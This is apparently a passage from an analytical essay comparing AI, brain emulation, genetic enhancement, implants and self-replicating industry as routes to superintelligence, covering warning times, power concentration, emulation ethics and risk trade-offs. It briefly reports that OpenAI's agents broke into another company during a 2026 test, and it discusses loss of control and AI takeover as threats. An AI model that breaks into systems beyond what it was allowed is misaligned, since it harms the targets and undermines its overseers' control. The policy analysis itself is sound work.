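Human ancestry is little reassurance that a heavily modified emulation would be safe. After many rounds of selection for test scores, the emulation resembles a trained AI more than its human original, and people would have fewer tools for inspecting it than for inspecting a trained AI. It might still be somewhat safer because it started with working human sympathies instead of a knowledge of them from books. How much of that advantage remained would depend on how many changes had been made to the original, and on whether anyone had watched each version long enough before making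 the next.

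## How the route changes speed, the balance of power and who can be harmed

Some routes would allow far more time than others to watch each version of a mind before making the next. The routes also differ in who would gain power over everyone else and who would suffer if things went wrong.

### From the first sign to decisive ability

Institutions can prepare only between the first sign visible to outsiders and when some group gains decisive ability, meaning it could overpower or outproduce everyone else.

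Genetic enhancement gives governments the most time to respond. Choosing among ten embryos raises IQ too little to alarm anyone, so the first clear sign would be the birth of children after many rounds of embryo selection in the laboratory. School tests would show a 50-point IQ gain by the time the children were about eight. They would need another twenty years to become experienced researchers, so even a government that waited for the test results would have that long to act.

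For AI, the first sign has arguably already appeared. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Nobody knows how many doublings of software efficiency separate today's models from decisive ability. If it takes five, and the first takes six months, all five would take about two years at Forethought's central estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, or 14 months at the most favourable end of its range. If the first takes three months, both figures halve. Outsiders would have less time than this because most of the evidence is inside the companies. They would have longer if the loop needed new chip factories, which are slow to build and hard to hide.

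Factories that build factories would be even more visible. An industry that used 1% as much energy as the world does now and doubled its use every year would match the world's present use in less than seven years.

For brain–computer interfaces, the warning sign would be healthy people choosing surgery because colleagues with implants do better work. After that, medical trials and the limited supply of surgeons would slow the spread of implants for years. But once the connected computer did most of the thinking, the remaining warning time would be the same as for AI.

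### Whether emulation could arrive suddenly

*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that emulation is more predictable than other AI because researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as roundworms first. The argument works well if computing power is the last thing researchers lack. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If the price of computing power falls by a factor of 1.5 every year, a project with a fixed budget would have to wait about 17 years between emulating a mouse and emulating a person. If it spent a hundred times as much on the person, it would still have to wait about six years.

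If neuroscience is the last piece, there may be no such wait. Fast computers and good scanners could be ready for years while brain models kept failing, and most people would conclude that the field was making no progress, until someone worked out how neurons learn.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely each case is. The model draws random dates for sufficient computing power, a working scanner and sufficient neuroscience, and emulation arrives on the latest of the three. Over 100,000 runs, computers came last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With different historical data on computing, neuroscience came last in 51% and computers in 32%. Sandberg says the inputs are largely guesses, so the model shows that a sudden arrival is a serious possibility but gives little indication of how probable it is.

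The state of the field in 2026 suggests that brain emulation would arrive suddenly. Enough chips exist to run an emulation, at about $40,000 an hour, but nobody knows the brain's learning rules. A breakthrough in neuroscience could produce emulations almost overnight, but only if someone had already scanned the brains, and scanning would be hard to keep secret because it needs thousands of microscopes. If AGI comes first, as seems likely, its arrival would also be a warning that emulation might follow within a year or two.

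The shock also depends on how many emulations people can afford to run at the start. Sandberg measures this by how many a million dollars would pay for, because an emulation becomes roughly competitive with a human worker at about that price. When computing power is the last technology to arrive in the model, a million dollars pays for one emulation at most. In the other cases it often pays for hundreds, and in extreme runs for billions. At 2026 prices, a million dollars would run one emulation for 25 hours. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.5 each year for twenty more years, an emulation would cost about $12 an hour, and a breakthrough then could put millions of emulations to work at once.

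Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) therefore conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggest less confidently that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, or "ems", Hanson (2016) expects a narrow and unanticipated transition if models of brain cells come last. Both could be right, since thousands of people might have scans on file while only one laboratory had the model needed to run them.

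### Who would have the head start

Owners can copy both AI workers and emulations, so the size of the new workforce depends on the number of chips. A company with a fifth of the world's chips could run about a fifth of the world's AI workers. A head start also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. A company six months ahead is twice as capable as its rival if ability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Rivals can close the gap by stealing the model or rediscovering its methods, but they have to do it faster as progress accelerates.

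With emulation, it also matters who owns the first scans. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job. This could happen if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, or if computers were already cheap enough to run the first emulations very fast. People scanned later would have less experience and no track record. Hanson expected this inequality to be worse the later emulation arrived, because computers keep getting cheaper. *Superintelligence 27* lists another consequence that Bostrom considered, which is that the group leading in emulation could extend its lead and then develop AI with little interference from others.

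That prospect could cause conflict before any emulation exists. A government that expects a rival to gain an almost unlimited workforce next year has a reason to steal the research, sabotage it or attack while it still can. It has much less reason if it expects the change to take decades. Bostrom worried, however, that a slow takeoff makes several competing powers more likely, which brings its own dangers.

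Conflict could also come afterwards, between emulations and everyone else. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Hanson on Econlib (2016), points out that emulations might live through years in a single day. A small risk of conflict in each of their generations would add up quickly for ordinary people. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, a thirty-year generation would pass in 11 days. If each generation carried a 1% risk of conflict, the risk over one calendar year would be about 28%. At five times human speed, which is closer to what present chips allow, the risk over thirty calendar years would be about 5%.

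Hanson answered this kind of worry in 1994 by asking why short people don't rise up tonight and kill all the tall ones. Short people live and work among tall people, and they know that another group might be next. Hanson concluded that emulations should share the same markets and institutions as everyone else, and that banishing them or treating them as property would invite revolt. The advice is sensible for slow emulations. But to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a one-minute conversation with an ordinary person would feel like almost 17 hours, and it is hard to see how the two groups could work side by side or become friends.

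### Stolen minds and stolen computers

A brain emulation is a file, so thieves could copy it. Hanson warned that someone who had one copy stolen might end up with millions of copies working as slaves in secret. Torture would leave no physical evidence. He expected emulations to be somewhat paranoid as a result. They might prefer robot bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in, and they might refuse to travel as data without strong encryption.

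Eckersley and Sandberg link the risk from emulation to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over what their processors do, but it is more likely to upset the balance between states if thieves can easily take processors over. An ordinary thief who hijacks a data centre still needs people to use it, whereas a thief with an emulated hacker could fill it with copies of the hacker, who could then hijack and fill more data centres. Power would go to whoever was best at breaking in, regardless of what they owned at the start.

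The value of open development also depends on computer security. When developers publish their methods, many groups can start at about the same time, and no company or government gets a monopoly. Each group can protect the emulations it runs if its computers are secure. Otherwise, people will run the published software on stolen machines, perhaps with stolen minds. Eckersley and Sandberg cite arguments that computers can be made secure, so they tentatively favour open science and free software for emulation research.

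That condition looks doubtful, at least for now, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test in 2026. AI may also help defenders find and repair weaknesses, so computers could be much safer by the time emulations exist. But an open project has to publish its code long before anyone knows whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage, and it can't take the code back.

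### Wages when workers can be copied

Hanson's 1994 article explains the economics with an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers her a loan to buy a computer that would run a copy of her, and the copy would repay the loan from its wages. She agrees as long as the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. Copying continues on these terms until lawyers' pay has fallen to the lowest amount that she or any other willing emulation would accept. Pay would fall this far even if most emulations refused to copy themselves, because a few willing ones are enough.

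Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the computer, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that job. Training would cost very little per worker. If training one emulation for a job costs $1 million and the cost is spread across 10,000 copies, it comes to $100 per copy. *The Age of Em* puts most wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware once companies have scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. In the book's scenario, copies of about a thousand people earn most of the money, and the economy doubles every few weeks, mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines.

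Ordinary people couldn't live on such wages, but Hanson expects them to grow rich from what they own. If the economy doubled every month and a person's shares kept pace, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. Someone with no savings would still have nothing, and would have no job. Hanson therefore advised people to swap part of their future wages for shares in advance. If that failed, he thought governments should tax emulations rather than ban them, and give the money to the people who lost out. Because emulations would be poorer per head than the people receiving the money, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

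Hanson's scenario assumes that AI is less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. That now looks wrong, so AI systems are more likely than emulations to be the workers who push wages down. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* likewise argues that if the supply of labour grows much faster than the supply of equipment, each extra worker adds less and pay falls. The number of chips grows quickly, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. In a textbook model where a third of income goes to the owners of equipment, a thousandfold increase in labour and a tenfold increase in equipment would cut wages to about a fifth of their old level. If AI also made everything five times as productive, wages would recover.

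Emulations with legal rights would keep their wages, however low, whereas an AI's earnings go to its owner. Hanson expects wages to take a larger share of the world's income in an emulation economy than they do now. The AI route could therefore concentrate wealth more than emulation would, even if both lowered pay by the same amount.

### Enhanced families and enhanced states

Genetic enhancement would give its first advantage to parents who can pay for it. With today's methods that advantage is small. A child selected from ten embryos gains 6.5 IQ points on average, and would pass on about half of that gain if the other parent was unselected. The advantage would grow only if families selected embryos in every generation and married among themselves. After four generations, or about a century, the gap might reach 26 points, enough to create something like a hereditary class, but a government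 would also have had time to offer selection to everyone.

The laboratory methods that Benson-Tilsen describes would also change the balance of power between states. At the estimated $100,000 per embryo, a government could pay for 10,000 births a year with $1 billion. If each child gained 50 IQ points and scores varied as much as usual, about 5,000 of them would have IQs above 150. About 1,600 children born in the United States each year would ordinarily score that high. A small country could overtake a large one in exceptional scientists, but its rivals would notice the programme and have twenty years to copy it before the children grew up.

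Implants would give power to the companies that run them. An adult who depended on one for work couldn't easily change suppliers, since that might mean another operation, and the maker could raise its prices or withdraw the service. Self-expanding industry would favour whoever owned the land, ore and energy it needed, and above all the states that controlled them. A country whose factories doubled every year would have 32 times as much industry after five years, and it could use that industry to make weapons.

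### What people could do to an emulation

Caplan doubts that a simulation would be conscious, but adds that if emulated people are conscious, their lives in Hanson's economy would be hard or even hellish. Nobody can yet settle whether emulations would be conscious. For emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy, quoted by BioEdge, under which researchers assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg argues that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the tail of an emulated mouse. The principle does not require proof of consciousness. Researchers who follow it risk being too kind to a program, which does much less harm than torturing a mind.

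Rights alone might not protect an emulation. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation could hold rights and still have a life not worth living, or be unable to say what it wanted. Its owner would then have to decide whether to switch it off or store it indefinitely.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, show how badly a project that looks responsible could treat an emulation. In their fictional example, set in 2080, a company builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her early versions live in something like dreams or psychosis. Later versions go through staged bereavements and false escapes, and engineers erase the memories and adjust the minds of those that react wrongly. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs, most of which come from steps meant to make Emma safe to release. The ten include destruction, suffering, deception, confinement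 and unpaid work.

The company might reply that Emma's life is good on balance, or that it could compensate her with pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer that companies would probably avoid the expense, as most meat producers do, and that treating someone well later doesn't undo a wrong. A pleasant life for one copy also can't compensate another that the company has deleted. Self-defence doesn't justify the deletions either, since many of those copies were too confused to threaten anyone. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until they can meet these objections.

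One stage of Emma's testing lasts ten million years for her but just under two years by the calendar. At 2026 prices, an hour of emulated experience costs $8,000, so that stage would cost about $700 trillion. If computing became 1.5 times cheaper every year until 2080, the same stage would then cost about $200,000. Computing may well not improve that fast for that long, but the calculation shows that the expense of running emulations protects them only for a while.

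Hanson is less troubled by deletion. In *The Age of Em*, most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task, and they see this ending as choosing not to remember part of their lives. Competition favours people who feel that way because they are cheaper to employ. Their consent would mean more than Emma's if they had held this view before anyone scanned them, but it would mean little if an employer had edited them until they agreed. Outsiders might not be able to tell which had happened.

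### Other AI systems, and children

There is much less agreement about whether other AI systems can suffer. When an emulation reports pain, the report comes from a copy of the processes that produce such reports in people. A language model has learned from human writing how people describe pain, so it could produce the same words without feeling anything, which makes its words poor evidence either way. Bradley and Saad still extend their argument to near-term AI, and warn that people have an incentive to discount the interests of systems they already use.

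The case that AI models can suffer is weaker than the case for emulations, but it may matter more in practice because it will arise first and on a larger scale. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expected emulations only in the distant future or after AGI, if ever. The chips needed for one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. If each copy had even a 1% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of sufferers would be above ten, compared with at most one for the emulation.

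Children are the clearest victims if genetic enhancement goes wrong, since nobody doubts that they can suffer and, unlike adults who choose an implant, they can't weigh the risks and consent beforehand. But no child consents to being born, so an objection to enhancement has to rest on more than lack of consent. Selection decides which child will exist, and a selected child with a good life can hardly complain, because the alternative was a different child. Editing changes a particular embryo, so a child with a faulty edit could say the procedure made their own life worse. If laboratory-grown eggs carried faulty chemical marks, some of the damage might not appear for decades.

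The warning times in the table are rough, and the one for industry assumes yearly doubling.

| Route | Warning time | Likely holders of power | Main danger | Main victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Months to a few years | AI companies and states with the most chips | Loss of control, or one group taking power for good | Everyone outside that group, and possibly AI systems |
| Whole brain emulation | Years if computers come last, perhaps months if neuroscience does | Owners of computers and of the first scans | Theft and mass copying of minds, and conflict with ordinary people | Emulations, and people who live on wages |
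| Genetic enhancement | 20 to 30 years | Families who can pay, and states with large programmes | Hereditary inequality | Children harmed by faulty methods, and those left unenhanced |
| Brain–computer interfaces and networks | Years, then the same as AI | Makers of implants and of the AI they connect to | Dependence on a supplier | Users |
| Self-expanding industry | About five to ten years | Owners of robots, land and energy, and the states that control them | An arms build-up, and competition for space and resources | People without property or military protection |

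## Whether to try to change which route comes first

AI may give institutions only months to react, while genetic enhancement would give them decades, so planners may want to bring a slower or safer route forward. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. It doesn't require stopping any technology for good. For example, the same vaccine saves far more lives if it arrives a year before an epidemic than a year after.

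The routes people most often want to bring forward are brain emulation and enhancing human intelligence. Either might make AI safer if it came first. But neither is likely to come first unless governments slow AI down, and work on either could speed AI up.

### Two transitions instead of one

Bringing emulation forward would still leave a second transition, to AI. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes a world with emulations as unstable. Either the emulations would build AGI, probably faster than ordinary people could, or the world would find some lasting way to stop AGI research.

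Let a be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, e the risk from the emulation stage, and a′ the risk from AI once emulations exist. The world gets through both stages with probability (1 − e)(1 − a′), so emulation first is better only if

(1 − e)(1 − a′) > 1 − a

which rearranges to

a′ < (a − e)/(1 − e)

If a is 20% and e is 10%, a′ has to be below 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. Emulations would have to cut the risk from AI almost in half just to keep the total risk from rising.

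| Risk from the emulation stage | If AI first carries 20%, the later AI risk must be below | If AI first carries 50%, the later AI risk must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.4% | 49.0% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 20% | can't break even | 37.5% |

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 50% should accept a fairly dangerous emulation stage if it would modestly reduce that risk. But if they put the risk from AI at 5%, they shouldn't accept an emulation stage with a 10% risk of catastrophe, however much it would reduce the risk from AI later.

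Salamon gives several reasons why a′ might be much lower than a. One is that a head start would allow more work on safety. By her figures, the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, a four-year lead would give them 4,000 years to design safety measures. At a more realistic five times human speed, they would get 20 years, which is still a long time compared with the few months that AI companies now have over each other.

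Emulations would also run faster as computers did, so an experimental AI wouldn't speed up relative to the emulated people watching it. This holds only while emulations can use faster hardware, and signal delays between chips may prevent that. The later risk from AI could even be higher than before if several groups of emulations raced to build it.

### When Bostrom would promote emulation

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considers promoting emulation a better idea for someone who

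- doubts that people can solve the problem of controlling AI by themselves;
- worries less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world of several competing powers;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time;
- wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

The right-hand column of the table shows why pessimism about control matters. Timing matters because a deliberate effort can change which route comes first only if both are expected at about the same time. As of 2026 they aren't, since a human emulation is unlikely before the late 2040s even on an optimistic forecast, while AI is already speeding up its own development. Unless AI stalls or governments hold it back, more money for emulation would mostly change how soon emulation follows AI.

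Waiting for a safer route would also carry risks. Bostrom considers them low compared with the risk of the step to AI. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the same reading-group notes, is less sure because of the Great Filter argument. Astronomers have found no sign, among some 10^22 detectable stars, of a civilisation that has spread through space, so at least one step from a lifeless planet to such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, the obstacle probably isn't an AI takeover, because an AI that spread through space would be just as visible. It might be some danger that comes before AI.

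The hard step may well be in our past, since nobody knows how unlikely the origin of life was, so the possibility that it lies ahead is a weak reason to hurry. But small yearly risks add up. At 0.2% a year, waiting 25 years for emulation would add about 5 percentage points of risk, which could cancel much of the benefit of waiting.

People who care only about those alive today have another reason to prefer speed, because superintelligence might cure diseases that would otherwise kill many of those people. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a ten-year delay would result in about 600 million deaths, or 7% of the world's population. On this view, the delay is justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than roughly seven percentage points. *Superintelligence 27* adds that the argument for speed weakens once society has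 a decent chance of extending life by other means.

### Partial emulations and neuromorphic AI

Emulation research might also make AI arrive sooner. Salamon says emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience (working out how to turn images of a brain into a running model). She thinks neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck and that extra funding could help there. But progress on any of the three also speeds up brain-like AI. Bostrom is particularly wary of faster hardware because it brings AI sooner and lets people build it with less understanding of how it works.

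In a 2026 *FAQ* about whether AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help, Benson-Tilsen says whole brain emulation would work but is "very dangerous". Critics of emulation research argue that it is harmful by default because of what researchers would learn before achieving emulation.

To emulate a person, researchers have to work out how neurons fire, how synapses change over hours and weeks, and how the parts of the brain fit together, among other things. Some of these problems are far easier than others, so researchers will probably solve some years before the rest. In the meantime they will have partial brain emulations, which reproduce some of the brain's useful workings but not a whole person. Even an accurate model of how one neuron changes over several days would count, because an AI company could use the same learning rule in its own system.

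The company wouldn't need the rest of the brain. It could fill the gaps with machine learning and keep whatever made the system more capable, which would produce neuromorphic AI. It is much easier to measure whether a system is useful than whether it is humane. Emulation projects would be tempted to fill gaps the same way, and might end up with something that behaves like a person for half a minute and then becomes steadily less human. On this argument, an emulation project does good only if it solves nearly all of the problems, because one that solves half of them and then stalls has helped AI without producing anyone trustworthy.

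Researchers could try to avoid this by working in secret until they finished. But the work would take many years and many people, any of whom might leave and take what they had learned with them. Copying a brain without understanding it would be safer in principle, but researchers have to build and test models of small pieces before they can trust a model of the whole, and those models are partial emulations. They could also leave out the rules of learning, but an emulation that can't learn would be of little use.

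Another proposal is to develop probes small enough to record signals inside cells throughout a living brain. Its supporters expect the probes to help faithful emulation more than loosely brain-like AI, because much of the brain's processing happens at that scale. They may be right about details that only a faithful copy needs, but the same recordings could reveal how synapses learn, which is probably what AI companies would most like to know.

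### How much the spillover matters

Bostrom thinks that getting neuromorphic AI instead of emulation would probably be bad. The usual reason is that neuromorphic AI would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align, and would lack the compassion that a copied person would have. The comparison with AI designed from scratch is weaker now, because today's leading models aren't carefully designed either. Neuromorphic AI might still be worse if it gave these models new abilities before anyone knew how to control their existing ones.

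Investors are already funding brain-inspired AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the startup is valued at $2.5 billion and wants to build brain-inspired models that need much less power than large language models. Such a company could quickly use a discovery made by an emulation project. It might also make the discovery first, in which case the emulation project would add little danger.

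So far AI seems to have gained little from detailed brain research. One rough estimate is that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. Critics reply that AI has gained little because neuroscientists haven't yet discovered much that AI developers could use, and that this would change if an emulation project came close to succeeding. They add that an emulation could protect people from AI only if it could do something AI couldn't, and that this ability would already exist in a computer, where others could copy it, before the emulation was finished.

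This is a good reply to people who hope emulations will outthink AI, but a weaker one to people who want emulations because they would trust them. An emulated safety inspector could be valuable even if it were no smarter than existing AI, and an AI company would gain nothing from the inspector's honesty.

The possibility of failure still makes the two-transition comparison less favourable. Suppose AI will otherwise come first, with a risk of 20%. If an attempt to put emulation first succeeds, emulation carries a 10% risk and AI then carries 5%, for a total of 14.5%. If the attempt fails, its spillover raises the risk from AI to 21%. The attempt lowers the overall risk only if its chance of success is above about 15%. If failure raised the risk to 23%, the attempt would need a chance of success above about 35%. Nobody can measure these numbers, but at the present pace of neuroscience even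 a 15% chance of success looks optimistic.

### The case for mapping brains anyway

Some people who agree that emulation projects are dangerous still support connectomics, the mapping of a brain's wiring. They distinguish the cortex, which they see as one large and fairly uniform learning system, from the deeper regions that produce innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and concern for others. An AI company would mainly want to know how the cortex learns. Thousands of studies have already examined small pieces of cortex, and a whole-brain map would add little because it shows what a brain has learned rather than how the brain learned it.

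Alignment researchers might learn much more from the deeper regions. If they understood how the brain produces compassion, they might be able to give an AI something similar. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and neuroscientists now describe about ten of them in detail each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A complete wiring map could show which groups to study first, but it wouldn't explain what each one does.

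Opponents answer that the map, and the tools for making it, would also make partial emulations easier to build. They point out that AI safety researchers have often wrongly expected their work to help safety more than it helped AI in general. This record is a reason for funders to be sceptical, but it doesn't refute the argument about the cortex.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Mapping the brain's wiring, or connectomics, is the fastest-advancing part of emulation research and probably the safest to support. The rules by which neurons learn are still missing, and both sides think working those out would be risky. So the case for connectomics supports mapping brains to help with alignment, but gives little support to a race to emulate people.

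### Smarter people and the risk from AI

Genetic enhancement doesn't require anyone to understand how neurons learn, so work on it would give AI researchers far less they could use. Its effect on AI would come from what the enhanced people chose to do. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably lower the risk that AI destroys humanity.

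One of Benson-Tilsen's arguments is the reversal test, which Bostrom has applied to human enhancement. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make AI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if people's present intelligence were exactly the best for handling AI. So more intelligence would probably help. Benson-Tilsen doesn't claim this is a proof. One gap is that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could do harm.

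More specifically, he argues that it takes more understanding to build an AI that benefits people than one that kills them. Similarly, anyone with a knife can injure a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Developers may also get only one chance with a superintelligence, in which case they couldn't learn by trial and error and would have to work out more beforehand.

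Smarter people might also reduce the demand for AI. If millions of exceptional scientists were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to risk building a machine that might do it faster. Some of those scientists would presumably warn against AGI, and AI developers would find it harder to dismiss critics who were clearly more able than they were and knew the technology just as well.

### How enhancement could backfire

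In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen also lists reasons why enhancement might raise the risk. He doesn't believe all of them, but some worry him.

Enhancing human intelligence would speed up work held back by a lack of good ideas more than work held back by a lack of time, money or political will. Theoretical research on new kinds of AI is short of good ideas, and governments can't easily regulate it because it needs no large data centres. Regulation depends more on explaining the danger to people, negotiating agreements and waiting for minds to change, which enhancement would speed up much less.

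Alignment research needs ideas too, but extra talent may help it less than it helps efforts to make AI more capable. People trying to make AI more capable can run many experiments at once, see quickly which ideas work and combine them. Alignment researchers can run fewer informative experiments, since some of the problems may not appear until a system is too powerful to test safely. They also need patience and sound judgement, which a higher IQ doesn't guarantee. Benson-Tilsen compares a more capable but no wiser humanity to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength.

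Even an equal speed-up might not help. Suppose that, without enhancement, AGI would take another 20 years and alignment another 40. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both, AGI takes 10 years and alignment 20. AGI still comes first, and governments, which haven't sped up, have 10 fewer years to act.

A reader of the list objects that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet hardly any of them work on the dangers of AI. This is fair evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make people choose the most important problem, but the few who do choose it might still benefit from more colleagues.

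Whether enhancement helped would depend heavily on the rules and rewards in place when enhanced people started work. If AI companies still offered the highest salaries and the most interesting problems, many enhanced people would join them. They would be more likely to work on alignment if an international agreement had already banned the most dangerous research. In *part 1*, Benson-Tilsen answers that a society that steers its cleverest people into dangerous work has a serious problem, which may take more intelligence to fix. But enhanced people would have to fix it before the AI they were helping to build became dangerous.

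### Stopping AI first

Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, want to enhance human intelligence and halt dangerous AI research. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him as saying he no longer believed present civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought people would need to become more intelligent first, because today's institutions can't tell real progress on alignment from bogus work.

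The website of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case. Its page *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* says that researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might recognise their own blind spots and get alignment right on the first try. It also relies on the hope that human values survive enhancement, and on people's ability to judge which very clever people are kind.

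*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, calls the attempt to keep up "doomed" but supports enhancement as a way for people to find another solution. Enhanced people wouldn't have to outwit a superintelligence if they could design it safely or persuade the world not to build it. This answers an objection in the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, that someone with an IQ of 200 might have no hope of controlling an AI with an IQ of 2,000.

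The idea of putting human intelligence first is old. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recounts how its author urged MIRI's predecessor in 2004 to warn people about unsafe AI and study intelligence amplification instead of trying to build a friendly AI itself. The halt is now the more developed half of the plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out MIRI's proposal for a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

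### If AI arrives first

Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that genetic enhancement will be "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, but he thinks people are too confident that it will. In his view, today's models get most of their skill by copying what people have written, which would explain their rapid progress without showing that they can develop new concepts. A reader replies that models also learn by attempting tasks and being scored, which can produce skills that nobody demonstrated. The acceleration of AI research measured in 2026 also makes short forecasts harder to dismiss.

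His other reply is that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AGI will probably come soon. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that AGI arrives and kills everyone, and that enhanced people would end the danger for good in year 50. Extra work now brings that forward to year 40. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived in the ten years between. At 5% a year this is

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 5.2%

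| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI within | Chance of no AGI after 25 years | Benefit of a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 28% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 7 years | 7% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.4% | 0.01 |

Benson-Tilsen gives the figures for 5% and 10%. At 20% the benefit almost disappears. But someone who is unsure which row is right shouldn't use only the most likely one. With an 80% weight on the bottom row and 20% on the top one, the benefit is still about one percentage point, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that AGI is further off than it looks. The table assumes that enhanced people would certainly end the danger, which is its weak point. If they had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, every benefit in the table would be a tenth as large.

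He also argues that few people work on enhancement, so one more person could make a bigger difference there than as the 3,000th person in AI safety. That supports spending something on enhancement, but doesn't make it a plan for the next decade.

A halt to AI would improve the prospects of genetic enhancement, but only if the halt were long. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives in 2040. A child conceived in early 2027 would then be 12. A comment on *part 2* estimates that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. Even on that schedule, the first children would reach 20 in the 2050s.

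Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a large enough project to enhance adults instead. He doubts that a smaller one would be quicker than the genetic route. Geneticists can learn from the DNA of people who already exist, whereas each method for adults would need new experiments lasting months or years.

### A head start during a moratorium

Emulation could come sooner than a generation of enhanced adults if AGI helped build it. Supporters of emulation can therefore hope for a moratorium in which the world stops short of superintelligence, uses the AI it already has to create emulations, and lets trusted emulated people help with what comes next. Would spending on emulation now improve the chances of finishing the work before such a moratorium collapsed?

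Suppose that emulation takes T months to build after the moratorium begins and that work done beforehand saves Δ months. Suppose too that the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The time saved matters only if the collapse would have come in the last Δ months of the original schedule. For a small Δ, the probability of that is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If h is tiny, the moratorium will probably last long enough anyway. If h is large, it will probably collapse long before anyone has finished. The product is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals

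Δ/(eT)

With a 12-month build and 0.3 months saved, this is

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

So even with the most favourable chance of collapse, the head start adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success. If the moratorium were expected to last five years, the head start would add about 0.4 points.

The 0.3 months is a guess about how useful today's research will be later. If the whole field spends $600 million before AGI arrives and that saves two months, an extra $100 million, a sixth as much, would save roughly a third of a month. The saving is small because much more capable AI would soon redo most of the earlier work. The result depends heavily on this guess. If earlier work could save six months of the twelve, the largest possible gain would be 25 percentage points.

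A rough estimate of the overall value has to include the chance that the situation arises at all. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the world agrees on a moratorium and that emulations would be useful during it. Suppose that having them in time would then lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With a typical gain of 0.3% from the head start, $100 million lowers the risk by

0.3% × 1% × 10% = 3 in a million

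That is a small probability, but if the catastrophe would kill everyone, it amounts to about 25,000 expected lives saved, at $4,000 each. The inputs are far too uncertain for that figure to mean much, but it does show that the small probability alone isn't enough reason not to spend the money. The reason has to be that the same money could lower the risk more in some other way.

Making the moratorium more stable looks like a better use of the effort. A moratorium with an expected length of 12 months has a 37% chance of outlasting a 12-month build. Doubling its expected length raises that chance to 61%, a gain of 24 percentage points, compared with 0.9 from the head start. Doubling the life of an international agreement may be extremely difficult, but it would help about as much as halving the time needed to build an emulation.

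### Using AI to build the other routes

Salamon also suggests that a limited form of AGI could build emulations, which could then build more capable AI. Emulation might therefore arrive before superintelligence. Since AGI will probably come before both, the order of emulation and superintelligence may be the only one people can still influence.

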